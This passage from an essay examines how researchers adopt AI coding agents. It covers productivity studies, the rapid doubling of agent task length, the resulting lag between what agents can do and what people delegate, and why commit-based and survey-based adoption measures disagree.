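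Some gains in output from AI assistants have appeared quickly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted for the four months of the study. They caution that a merged pull request is not the same as value delivered. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, so a gap between use and benefit is possible.

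A researcher who keeps her old routine and lets an agent write the code may be at the same stage as a factory that replaced its steam engine with a single electric motor. To gain more, a group might have to plan many experiments in advance, write automatic checks for all of them, and use meetings to compare results rather than assign work. Groups can try such changes within months, whereas factory owners had to wait until it paid to build a new factory. The delay should be much shorter than forty years, but the earlier cases are not a good basis for estimating it.

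### A tool that changes while it spreads

PyTorch gained features between 2017 and 2019, but someone who learned it in 2017 could still write a training program in much the same way two years later. Adoption figures for PyTorch therefore referred to roughly the same tool throughout its rise. Agents change too fast for their adoption figures to be comparable over time in the same way. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, doubles roughly every four months.

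At that rate, the length of task that agents can handle would double two to eight times in the 0.7 to 2.7 years between 10% and 50% adoption. If agents can handle a one-hour task at the start, they could handle a four-hour task after 0.7 years and a 256-hour task, more than six working weeks, after 2.7 years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But after even a few more doublings, the researchers who bring adoption to 50% would be adopting a quite different tool from the one the first 10% adopted.

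It helps to separate the lag in starting to use agents from the lag in using what they can newly do. Suppose researchers always hand over tasks of the length that the best agents could manage $L$ months earlier. With a doubling time of $d$ months, agents can then handle tasks longer than the ones researchers give them by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, and researchers lag one year behind, then agents can complete tasks eight times as long as the ones researchers delegate to them. That ratio stays the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, so researchers could delegate longer tasks every month and still never use all of what agents can do.

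Some evidence suggests that people's use of AI changes more slowly than its capabilities. Anthropic found in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months from October 2025 to April 2026. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have risen 3.4-fold in that time. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic estimated value from freelance job postings and new users with simple tasks may have pulled the average down, but the two growth rates are very far apart.

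Suppliers can sometimes shorten this lag by providing a new technology without requiring users to choose it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching automatically to a thinking model where that seemed useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Automatic differentiation reached most researchers in a similar way, as part of frameworks they had chosen for other reasons. Subscribers to a coding agent also get each new model automatically, though they may keep giving it the same small tasks.

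This makes measured uptake easy to misread. Many studies look for commits from an agent's own account on a code-hosting site. According to *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, that method found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 Claude Code commits found by a broader search. A change in how an agent signs its work could therefore make adoption appear to jump or collapse. Counting projects that contain instruction files for an agent can overstate current use, because the files can remain after people stop using it. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with such files for Claude, and 36% of them had no commit they could attribute to it. People may have tried Claude in those projects and abandoned it, or they may still be using it in ways that leave no signature.

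Estimates of how many scientists have adopted coding agents vary widely with the method. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of a study by Yang, reports that 331 (2.1%) of 15,933 scientists with active GitHub accounts had made commits tagged with Claude Code by February 2026. At about the same time, 20% of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey said they had adopted coding agents. The groups differ and the survey covered more than one agent, but much of the tenfold gap probably comes from private code and untagged commits, which the GitHub count misses.

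The share of projects that use an agent can also rise slowly while work inside those projects changes quickly. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* reports that agents' share of commits in adopting projects rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter. That implies a takeover time of about nine months, compared with about three years for the share of GitHub projects with any trace of an agent. Both series could be accurate, but someone who saw only one of them would misjudge the pace of adoption.

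A better measure would keep the task fixed. An annual survey could ask machine learning researchers whether, in the past month, they had given an agent an experiment that would have taken them a full day, and whether they had used the result. Better agents would raise the share who said yes only if more researchers trusted them with the work.
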